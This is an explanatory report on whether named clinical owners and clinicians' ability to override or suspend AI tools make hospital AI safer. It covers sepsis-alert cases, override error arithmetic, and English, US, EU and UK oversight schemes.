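# Named physician owners and human override of clinical AI: do they make deployed tools safer?

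## What a named clinical owner does and what an override is

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to predict which patients will deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans, draft notes and suggest treatment. All of these tools make mistakes, and hospitals and regulators often rely on clinicians to stop those mistakes from reaching patients. A *named clinical owner* is an identified clinician who is accountable for one AI tool throughout its use, ideally with authority to restrict or stop it. A *reviewing clinician* is the doctor or nurse who sees the tool's output for a particular patient and decides whether to act on it. People call both jobs "human oversight", and one person can hold both.

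Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert that shows the difference. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, the usual protocol after such a flag. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, and he warned that her kidneys were not working well enough and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

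This story relies on Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, uses the word "reportedly" in its description. The woman may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, so a hospital counting this tool's errors would first have to decide whether "the output" means the alert alone or also the order that follows it.

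### Who can act on a bad alert

As the reviewing clinicians, Hart and the physician could change this woman's care within minutes, but they could not keep the next dialysis patient with low blood pressure from getting the same flag and protocol.

The named clinical owner's job is to look after that next patient. Scientific American's account mentions no owner at the Nevada hospital, but Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, has a procedure that shows what one would do. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes it, and Economou works in Duke's AI governance programme. Each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. When someone reports a safety event and flags AI involvement, the two owners look for the root cause with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team, then put the remedy in place.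 For the sepsis alert, they might change the protocol so that a flag no longer leads straight to fluids for a patient on dialysis.

The owner answers to a governance committee. Joyce and colleagues recommend that this committee keep an inventory of every clinical AI tool and the person accountable for each, determine who makes final safety decisions, and prepare plans for pausing or retiring a tool in an emergency. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI tools in heart medicine, also calls for a named clinical owner and an oversight body. The oversight body approves the tool's intended uses, its prohibited uses, and the measurements that staff will monitor before anyone switches it on.

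The vendor supplies the model and its updates but does not run the ward. Under the cardiovascular framework, the hospital remains responsible for authorizing and overseeing the tool locally, and it should keep its own record of which version is running. Joyce and colleagues add that a hospital needs an internal technology owner even for a tool it bought.

### Overriding an output and suspending a tool

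An *override* is when a reviewing clinician rejects or changes a single AI output. A *suspension* switches off or restricts a whole tool. The European Union's AI Act lists the two powers separately. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system itself with a stop button or something similar.

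When an alert flagged one of her cancer patients for sepsis, Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in Sacramento, was sure that the algorithm had failed to account for his leukemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, even though doing so could expose him to infection and raise his costs.

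The other episode involved the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that UC Davis Health introduced in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe found its alerts vague, and following up on them often turned up nothing. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, and it told Scientific American that the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Dropping the device ended all its future alerts, both true and false, which overriding individual alerts could not have done.

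Overrides should catch the errors that come from *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in one experiment. Participants acted on false alerts, and they missed more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. Measurements of the bias vary a good deal. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put it at 7% among 28 pathology experts.

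If Beebe was right about her patient, the blood draw was a commission error, but automation bias did not cause it. She distrusted the alert and complied because of the rules around it, so more training in scepticism would not have helped her.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means having a task and doing it, accountability means answering for how it went, and liability means paying for harm or bearing some other legal sanction. Writers on medical AI often blur the three. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of that literature, notes that authors can use the words interchangeably. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, finds similar confusion between legal liability, treating clinicians' duties, hospital governance and vendors' obligations.

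In the Nevada case, Hart had the task of giving the fluids, but the charge nurse would have had to answer for insisting on them. If the woman had been harmed and her family had sued, they might have named the hospital, a clinician or the vendor, and liability would have depended on law that has little to do with whose task it was to give the fluids.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats a role-based duty as necessary for liability and, where an organisation has assigned its roles properly, for moral accountability, but as sufficient for neither. *Artificial intelligence in health care* sets out two further conditions for moral accountability that many philosophers accept: the person had control over the decision, and they understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who fails to meet either condition has an excuse, unless the failure came from their own recklessness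 or negligence. An owner with no power to stop a tool lacks control of it, and a nurse who sees a score without an explanation may not understand the decision well enough.

Such a person can still be blamed. *What's my role?* (2024) uses the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) instead propose dividing accountability among developers, hospitals and clinicians according to what each could control and prevent. They say that this is not settled European law.

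### What has to happen before either role prevents harm

Putting a name on a form does not protect anyone. For a named clinical owner to make a tool safer, a whole sequence has to hold:

name → authority and time → monitoring → detection → suspension or repair

Joyce and colleagues write that clear accountability for each tool is "often lacking in practice", and they remind hospitals to reassign it when people change jobs. Even a named owner may lack the authority or time to do the work. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* tells organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which a job title alone does not provide.

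Monitoring and detection are hard because a tool can keep operating within its normal range while its clinical usefulness declines, which Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) call silent failure in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*. Incident reports suit sudden, visible events, so they pick up this decline late. Patients can do little to help, since most of them cannot tell that an AI tool was used in their care.

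An owner who has found the fault must still be able to act on it. If the ward has no other way to do the work, switching the tool off disrupts care, so the owner has a strong reason to leave it running. This is why Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow ready before the tool goes live.

For the reviewing clinician the sequence is different:

seeing the output → doubting it → overriding it → the system obeying

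The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician in this position as the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. When a tool misses a problem, clinicians have no alert to reject, and only one who examines the patient independently will find it.

Clinicians need evidence to question a tool's output. Hart's doubt came from a catheter in plain view, and a clinician who reads only the record that the model has already processed has much less evidence to use. A tool's reliability can also make clinicians less likely to doubt it. AHRQ notes that people monitor automation poorly when it rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it does make. Madeira and colleagues describe psychiatrists who could remain formally responsible while in practice deferring to the machine.

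Beebe had doubts but did not override, because she needed permission. Hart did override, but he had to override a protocol and a charge nurse as well as software. If the nurse had handed the bag of fluid to a colleague, his refusal would not have helped the patient.

Every step must succeed for an override to work, so the probabilities multiply. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewing clinicians reject or correct. Suppose they notice 90% of wrong outputs, doubt 90% of those they notice and override 90% of those they doubt. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the system carries out only 90% of those overrides, review actually stops about 66% of wrong outputs. If any of these rates is zero, review stops none. The probabilities in the owner's sequence multiply in the same way, but each failure matters more because a fault the owner misses continues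 to affect every patient the tool is used on.

### When review adds errors

Clinicians can catch an AI tool's mistakes by overriding it, but they also reject output that was correct. Rejecting a correct output is called a *wrongful override*.

Suppose the tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewing clinicians catch 60% of the wrong ones, so 160 get through. They also wrongly override 2% of the 9,600 correct ones, which adds 192 errors. The total is 352, a modest improvement on the 400 errors without review. If they catch only 40% of the wrong outputs, 240 get through, and the same 192 wrongful overrides bring the total to 432, which is worse than with no review.

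| Catch rate | Wrong outputs that get through | Wrongful overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 60% | 160 | 192 | 352 |
| 48% | 208 | 192 | 400 |
| 40% | 240 | 192 | 432 |

In general, with N outputs, W of them wrong, a catch rate c and a wrongful-override rate w:

errors after review = W(1 − c) + (N − W)w

Review reduces the number of errors only when the wrong outputs caught, Wc, outnumber the correct outputs rejected, (N − W)w. In this example the break-even catch rate is 192 ÷ 400, or 48%. It is this high because the 2% wrongful-override rate applies to 24 times as many outputs as the catch rate does.

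The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output always leads to the right decision and that overriding a correct one always leads to a wrong decision. It also weights every error equally, though real errors differ in how much harm they do. If a wrong output that gets through does twice the harm of a wrongful override, review with a 40% catch rate is better than no review after all, with 672 units of harm compared with 800. For a sepsis alert, either kind of error could be worse, since needless fluids can injure a patient and delayed treatment can be fatal.

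The named clinical owner can reduce the number of wrong outputs the tool produces, which was 400 in this example. Suppose the owner finds a fault and gets it repaired, so that only 200 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong. With a 60% catch rate and 2% wrongful overrides, 80 wrong outputs get through and clinicians reject 196 correct ones, for a total of 276 errors, down from 352. But the repaired tool would have produced only 200 errors with nobody reviewing it, and clinicians would now need a catch rate above 98% for their review to reduce errors. A good owner can therefore make review harder to justify unless clinicians also become more selective about what they reject.

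A hospital could not learn any of this from its override log. With 400 wrong outputs and a 60% catch rate, the log would contain 432 overrides, of which 192 (44%) would be mistakes. To identify the mistaken overrides and the 160 wrong outputs that nobody questioned, someone has to establish the right answer for each case independently of both the tool and the clinician.

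## How a clinician is made accountable for a tool

A hospital can choose to put one clinician in charge of an AI tool, as Duke does, or an outside body can require it to. England comes closest to requiring it. Its health IT standards oblige both the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it to nominate a clinician to oversee the system's safety. American guidance mostly describes committees instead. The US and EU rules that rely on clinicians let hospitals choose the clinician and, for the most part, decide how much power that person has.

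### England's two clinical safety officers

DCB0129 is the standard for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for hospitals, general practices and other care organisations. They cover health IT in general, so an AI tool falls under the same rules as an electronic patient record. Both require a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician such as a doctor or nurse who is responsible for overseeing a system's clinical risk management. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and enough training in clinical safety and risk management.

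This officer is the closest equivalent to a named clinical owner in any national scheme described here, but only a loose one. The officer deals with risk, can cover many systems, and may be neither the manager who bought a tool nor the consultant whose ward depends on it.

Suppose an English hospital wanted to buy a sepsis alert like the one in Nevada. The manufacturer would go first, under DCB0129. Its clinical safety officer would run or oversee workshops in which staff take each function of the product and ask what could go wrong with it. Someone might ask what happens when the alert fires for a patient on dialysis. The answer would go into the *hazard log*, a formal record of every hazard the team has considered, the harm it could do, the controls against it and the risk that remains. An entry might look like this:

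| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Staff give fluids to a dialysis patient because the alert flagged sepsis |
| Possible harm | Fluid collects in the patient's lungs |
| Control | The screen shows the patient's dialysis status next to the flag |
| Remaining risk | Staff start the protocol without reading the screen |

The manufacturer then writes the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe to release. Much of the material comes from the hazard log.

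The hospital can ask for these documents, and the manufacturer should hand them over. Under DCB0160 the hospital must then make its own assessment, because a manufacturer cannot know, for example, that a charge nurse on one ward starts fluids as soon as the alert fires. The hospital's own clinical safety officer would look for such hazards and might add a control, such as requiring a physician to check the patient's kidney function before the nurse starts fluids.

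Both standards require the clinical safety officer to approve the safety case report. At the hospital, top management then authorises the deployment and accepts the remaining risk. The officer has leverage before launch because a hospital that went live without an approved report would be breaking the standard.

The officer's position is weaker after launch. NHS England lists the officer's duties as running or overseeing hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and keeping the documents in order. The list includes no power to switch a system off. An officer who concluded that the alert was harming dialysis patients could record the harm, reassess the risk and press for a suspension, but managers would make the decision unless the hospital had given the officer that authority.

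The standards still apply after launch. Organisations have to log safety incidents throughout a product's life and reassess its risks as they learn more. They should report incidents that matter beyond one site to the manufacturer, the body that commissioned the service and a national reporting service. If ten English hospitals had been using the Nevada alert, a report from one might have warned the other nine about the risk to dialysis patients.

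Small organisations have trouble filling the role. NHS England accepts that a single general practice may have nobody with the expertise, and suggests asking the local commissioner or a network of neighbouring practices for advice. Regional boards can also help with the work. The practice is still responsible, so the people who understand the risk assessment may work for a different organisation from the people who answer for it.

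Safety cases get little outside checking. A buyer who reads the manufacturer's safety case has a reason to be critical. No comparable outside reader routinely checks the hospital's own safety case, and the hospital picks the officer who approves its report.

### Legal force and the 2026 review

NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which means taking them into account. Parliament has since strengthened the law so that information standards can bind organisations (from 7 July 2025) and IT suppliers (from 5 February 2026). Neither change applies to the current versions, which date from 2018, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

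Those revisions are in preparation. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and identified serious gaps, including in AI governance. They also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules. NHS England concedes that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI.

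One difficulty is that the 2018 versions suit software that a company designs, builds and delivers once, while many suppliers now release small changes continuously. A hospital could therefore hold a sound safety case for a version it no longer runs. Participants widely supported a tiered scheme, similar to the classes used for medical devices, that would require more of high-risk systems and allow flexibility for others.

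NHS England then opened a public consultation, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), on 29 June 2026, with a closing date of 11 September. It mainly sought the views of people who already work with the standards. The next step is a report on the responses with a proposed approach to revision. New templates and guidance could come quickly, while other changes will take longer. Until revised standards appear, English hospitals that deploy AI tools will keep using the 2018 version.

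### Committees and owners in American hospitals

American hospitals have no national equivalent of the clinical safety officer. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted organisational procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Existing guidance differs on whether an individual or a committee should be accountable for a tool.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, recommends three tiers of accountability, which Justice (2025) describes in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, an article for the AMA's news service. Executive leaders, often including the chief medical, nursing and quality officers and the hospital's senior lawyer, set the direction and delegate the work. Below them, advisory councils review technologies, deal with clinical concerns and make sure that new tools work with existing systems.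 In the third tier, front-line staff in each specialty help to develop and deploy tools for their own area.

Despite the article's title, the three tiers do not include an owner for each tool. The article leaves each organisation to answer the question "Who will be accountable for oversight and compliance?" If a hospital adopted the model unchanged, an emergency nurse worried about the sepsis alert could raise it with colleagues in the specialty tier, who could take it to a council, which could take it to the executives. Each group would have a legitimate interest in the problem, but nobody would be responsible for fixing it. A hospital can avoid this by naming an owner for each tool when it sets up the tiers, and the AMA's emphasis on delegation arguably encourages this.

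Hospitals oversee AI tools in different ways, even when they have thought about it for years. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group of six US health systems with established AI governance and on interviews with others. Some systems require every tool to have a person, chosen in advance, who is responsible for monitoring its use. Others schedule audits by the governance team so that they can update or retire tools that prove less useful than expected. Monitoring often concentrates on the pilot and the weeks after launch, though many interviewees acknowledged that it needs to continue.

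Authority to stop a tool also varies, and it often lies with someone other than the person who monitors it. Parker and colleagues found that in some health systems, whoever funds the tool decides whether to adopt or retire it. In others, the decision belongs to the review team, a larger governance group, or executives. Some governance groups can veto a tool, while others can only advise. If decision-makers want a tool despite an advisory group's warning, they may ask the group to find ways to reduce the risk.

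Outside pressure has sometimes pushed hospitals to name the people responsible for their tools. In 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of their commercial decision-making tools and contact details for whoever was responsible for evaluating each one for unequal effects on different groups. According to Parker and colleagues, hospitals realized from the request that they needed a central inventory. But the request concerned only bias, and the person a hospital named may still have no power over the tool.

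Duke combines individual owners with committee oversight. After a safety event, the tool's clinical and model owners carry out the remedy, while a clinical reviewer from AI governance records the severity, the root cause and the steps taken. Serious events go to the governance leadership. Dashboards track how often problems occur, how severe they are, and which tool and location they involve, so people other than the owners can also see when something is wrong.

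Joyce and colleagues recommend a similar separation for hospitals generally. A deployment team that includes experts in the clinical workflow and the technology proposes the tool and writes the plan for managing its risks. The plan sets the thresholds that will trigger action, including a pause, and must name the individuals responsible for each task. A governance team reviews the plan, and where possible nobody should sit on both teams. Whoever makes final safety decisions could belong to either team or be a senior member of the hospital's AI governance body. Many hospitals call the workflow expert a "business owner" or "champion", and neither title requires the holder to be a clinician.

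Bryan Health relies more heavily on groups. Joyce and colleagues describe a central workgroup that sorts proposed AI tools and sends those needing full review to five specialist groups, covering clinical matters, technology and security, law, quality, and data. Each group uses its own 12-question assessment, and the central workgroup combines the results into one risk profile. Nearly all of this happens before launch. Bryan is still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch, when an owner would be most useful.

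In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, jointly published guidance called *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends a formal governance structure with a mix of expertise, local monitoring of tools after launch, and regular reports to the hospital's board. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events, so a sepsis alert that nearly led to a patient getting harmful fluids would qualify even if the patient was unharmed. The guidance is voluntary and focuses more on governance structure than on making a clinician accountable for each tool. Hospitals could face much stronger pressure to follow it if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation.

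### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the reviewing clinician and has no requirement for a named clinical owner. Some software escapes regulation as a medical device because a clinician can check the reasoning behind its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and software must meet four conditions to qualify:

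- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

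The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how to meet the fourth condition. The maker should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unusual.

This test covers what the maker intends and provides. It does not require evidence that clinicians on a busy ward read the explanation, or that they catch errors when they do. The maker first judges whether its own product qualifies, though the FDA can disagree. A product that qualifies can reach patients without FDA review, so the reviewing clinician may be the first person outside the company to examine how it behaves.

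Urgency complicates the test. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA cited software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or stroke as an example of a regulated device. It reasoned that people short of time are more likely to rely on automated advice because they cannot properly weigh other information.

The FDA relaxed one part of the guidance when it revised it in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation when it could have listed several options fell outside the exemption. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This avoids padding the list with poor alternatives, but clinicians then see no competing option and have to notice unaided when the software is wrong about there being only one. The statutory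 requirement for independent review has not changed, and catching these errors now depends more on it.

Many other tools never reach this test. Joyce and colleagues point out that software for administration or documentation often falls outside the FDA's authority, and sometimes outside federal regulation altogether. The hospital then decides whether anyone owns such a tool.

### The EU's duty to assign oversight

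Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, called deployers. A hospital using such a system must assign oversight to suitable people, follow the system's instructions, monitor its operation and keep the logs under the hospital's control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

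That last duty goes further than anything in the English standards or the American guidance because it obliges a hospital to stop using a tool. But it falls on the organisation. The Act requires human oversight of the system, without specifying that the overseer be a clinician or that each tool have its own. A hospital could comply by assigning oversight to every doctor who uses the sepsis alert, without naming a clinical owner. Somebody would still have to collect those doctors' doubts and recognise when the threshold for suspension had been reached. The Act allows a hospital to give that task to one named clinician, which would be the easiest way to meet the duty.

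National market surveillance authorities check compliance, and a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by name, including software that triages emergency patients. The later date covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including most AI medical devices that need outside certification.

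Which systems count as "high-risk" is still under discussion. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying systems. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, responded that devices combining fixed rules with AI could face legal uncertainty. Many clinical alerts could fit that description, and a hospital cannot know whether it has Article 26 duties for a tool until someone classifies it.

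### What the UK National Commission recommended

Neither the English nor the EU scheme specifies how much a hospital can expect of the clinicians it names. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, including on responsibility. It published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September.

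The MHRA (2026) summary of 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence reports strong consensus that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution. Respondents also wanted clinicians to keep responsibility for clinical judgement. They disagreed about whether the clinician who used the tool, the hospital that deployed it or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they cannot show which arrangement is safer.

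The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists recommendations 24 to 34 of the 44 under this theme. Under recommendation 28, contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state who delivers each risk control and who meets each regulatory requirement. Recommendation 30 calls for national guidance on what a hospital needs before it can use AI well, and recommendation 33 calls for providers to train their staff.

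HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants clearer contracts so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. The Commission also wants patients to have redress when their care falls below what they could reasonably expect. For the sepsis alert, a contract might require the manufacturer to report any change in the model's accuracy and the hospital to check how its wards respond to flags.

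Organisations can share responsibility in this way and still name individuals. DCB0129 and DCB0160 already divide the work between two organisations and require a clinician in each. The risk is that organisations stop at the contract, when a clause that commits "the provider" to monitor a tool still needs someone there to do it. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety across England, says that no single organisation can manage AI's risks alone and welcomes the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability.

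In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, said the Commission had rightly recognised the danger of clinicians becoming a "liability sink". She was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. If that law stays as it is, a doctor can still take the blame for a software error even if the hospital has a well-drafted contract with its supplier.

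The proposals would also give hospitals more to do. The Commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and staged authorisation, in which new models run under close supervision before they receive fuller approval. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026).

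The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists ten priorities for the following year, including stronger accountability through a culture of safety and reporting. The response does not immediately change the law, so an NHS hospital's duty to nominate a clinician still comes from DCB0160.

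### The schemes compared

Only the English standards and Duke's procedure routinely put a clinician in charge of a tool's safety, and neither clearly lets that clinician stop the tool without anyone else's approval.

| Scheme | Who answers for the tool | What they must do | Power to stop it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 (England, manufacturers) | A named clinical safety officer | Oversee the hazard log, approve the safety case report | Can withhold approval before release | Buyers, who can ask for the documents |
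| DCB0160 (England, care organisations) | A named clinical safety officer | Assess local hazards, approve the local safety case report | Can withhold approval before launch; top management authorises use | Mainly the organisation itself |
| AMA three-tier model (US, voluntary) | Executives, councils and specialty staff | Set direction, review tools, help deploy them | Left to each hospital | Executive leadership |
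| Duke Health (one US health system) | A clinical owner and a model owner for each tool | Investigate safety events, carry out the remedy | No stated power to act alone | A separate AI governance team |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (US, voluntary) | A governance structure | Set policy, monitor tools, report to the board | Left to each hospital | The hospital's board |
| FDA independent-review test (US) | No owner; relies on the reviewing clinician | Review the basis for each recommendation | Can reject one output only | The maker first; the FDA can disagree |
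| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deploying organisation, through people it assigns | Oversee and monitor the system, report risks | The organisation must suspend use if it sees a serious enough risk | National market surveillance authorities |
| UK National Commission (accepted, not yet law) | Manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators, each for a share | Meet duties set out in contracts and guidance | Depends on rules still to come | The MHRA, with stronger enforcement powers |

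## The arguments for and against relying on a named physician

The case for giving each AI tool a named clinical owner has four premises:

- Committees approve tools but do not watch them afterwards.
- When many people share responsibility for a tool, each can assume that someone else is checking it.
- A clinician can recognise output that makes no clinical sense.
- One person can act faster than a group.

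If all of these claims hold, a tool with an owner should harm fewer patients than the same tool without one. The claims are empirical, and a hospital could test them against its own minutes, staff and incident records. A good deal of the criticism instead addresses the moral question of whether it is fair to make a physician answer for software that a company built. Much of it also concerns the reviewing clinician, called the "clinician in the loop", so an objection can be right about that role without applying to the owner.

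### What committees do after launch

The newsletter AI Health Pulse complains that committees review a tool, recommend conditions and write minutes, then step back once the tool goes live and leave clinicians to carry the risk. By the next meeting, the vendor has updated the model, staff have found new uses for it, and it has influenced hundreds of patient encounters. When someone comes to harm, the minutes record the concerns people raised but often not who accepted the risk.

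This opinion piece draws on its author's experience in large health systems. It also cites a review of 35 governance frameworks, apparently Hussein, Zink and colleagues' *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), as showing that controls after launch are the most persistent gap. But gaps in written frameworks are weak evidence of how committees behave. Better evidence comes from Parker and colleagues, whose interviewees described a drop in monitoring after the first weeks of use.

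Instead of naming an owner, a hospital could have its committee monitor tools after approving them, as Duke's governance team does by tracking problems on dashboards. But someone still has to check the dashboard between meetings, and that person is effectively an owner.

Money is a problem for both arrangements. Hussein and colleagues write that existing frameworks often assume extensive resources, which shuts out smaller organisations. A hospital that cannot staff a committee after launch may also be unable to free one doctor for an afternoon a week.

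The newsletter calls for a named executive, so its argument supports naming an owner but not requiring that the owner be a physician. It also overstates Texas law by saying an act that took effect in January 2026 makes ownership explicit. The duty it describes is for practitioners to give patients written notice of AI use, which a doctor can do even if nobody monitors the tool.

### Diffused responsibility

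The argument from diffused responsibility is that when several groups could check a tool, each may reasonably assume that another will. Suppose the sepsis alert starts to flag too many dialysis patients. The nurses assume the informatics team checks its accuracy, the informatics team assumes the vendor does, and the vendor assumes the hospital would complain if anything were wrong, so nobody checks.

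Two checkers can be better than one even if sharing the job makes each less careful. If a single owner has an 80% chance of spotting a fault, two people who each have a 60% chance and work independently will do better, spotting it 84% of the time, because the chance that both miss it is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If sharing the job cuts each person's chance to 50%, the pair will do worse than the single owner, spotting it only 75% of the time. The break-even is about 55%, so sharing does net harm only if it cuts each person's chance from 80% to below that. But two people who rely on the same vendor report will tend to miss the same faults, and then the second checker adds little.

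Other writers want responsibility shared more widely. The JAMA Summit report on medical AI, as Stanford Medicine (2025) summarises it, calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to be involved throughout a tool's life. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* supports sharing responsibility because a doctor performing an endoscopy cannot inspect the model's training data, modify an update, or detect alone that the model's inputs have drifted from that data. Like the UK's National Commission, it would give developers, hospitals and clinicians separate duties.

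This conflicts less than it seems with the case for an owner, because diffusion happens when several people hold the same task, and the gastroenterology proposal gives each person a different one. *From model failure to system harm* similarly divides the work and examines who owns each step between the model's output and its effect on the patient. A named clinical owner could be the person who notices that nobody has taken one of those steps.

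Naming a physician may also change how other staff behave. Nurses who know that one doctor is responsible for the alert may report more problems, because they know whom to tell, or fewer, because they assume the doctor has already seen them. Experiments on accountability for using automation mostly concern the diligence of the person held accountable, so they provide little evidence about how colleagues respond.

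### Recognising bad output

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), law professor W. Nicholson Price II writes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the hospital. The hope is that this provider will catch the tool's mistakes, as Hart did in refusing to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter.

Price thinks regulators rely far too much on clinicians to oversee AI tools. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports his argument that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate these tools. One of his examples is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another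 hospital who saw a single X-ray with a plausible reading would have had little chance of working that out. Price adds that clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even with tools meant to explain the output.

Absurd outputs are the easiest for clinicians to catch. AHRQ warns of *functional fixedness*, in which people struggle to think beyond the most obvious solution. If a model suggests a plausible diagnosis, clinicians may be less likely to consider a rarer one, even when they should. They could therefore catch nearly every absurd output and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

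Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue more generally in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in JAMA, that hospitals should not rely on human vigilance to make AI safe because it is unreliable. They would still keep it, and they suggest ways to design AI use so that it works better. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet. They argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, which reassures people more than it protects them.

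A more radical objection is that the clinician's judgement makes the result worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone outperformed people who had access to the same systems. If that were true on the wards, clinicians' changes would do more harm than good on average. The article acknowledges that these tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and results differ on other tasks. *The doctor's blind spot* describes a University of Washington evaluation in which AI-written clinical notes scored below human-written ones for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The researchers concluded that the software could not yet replace human review.

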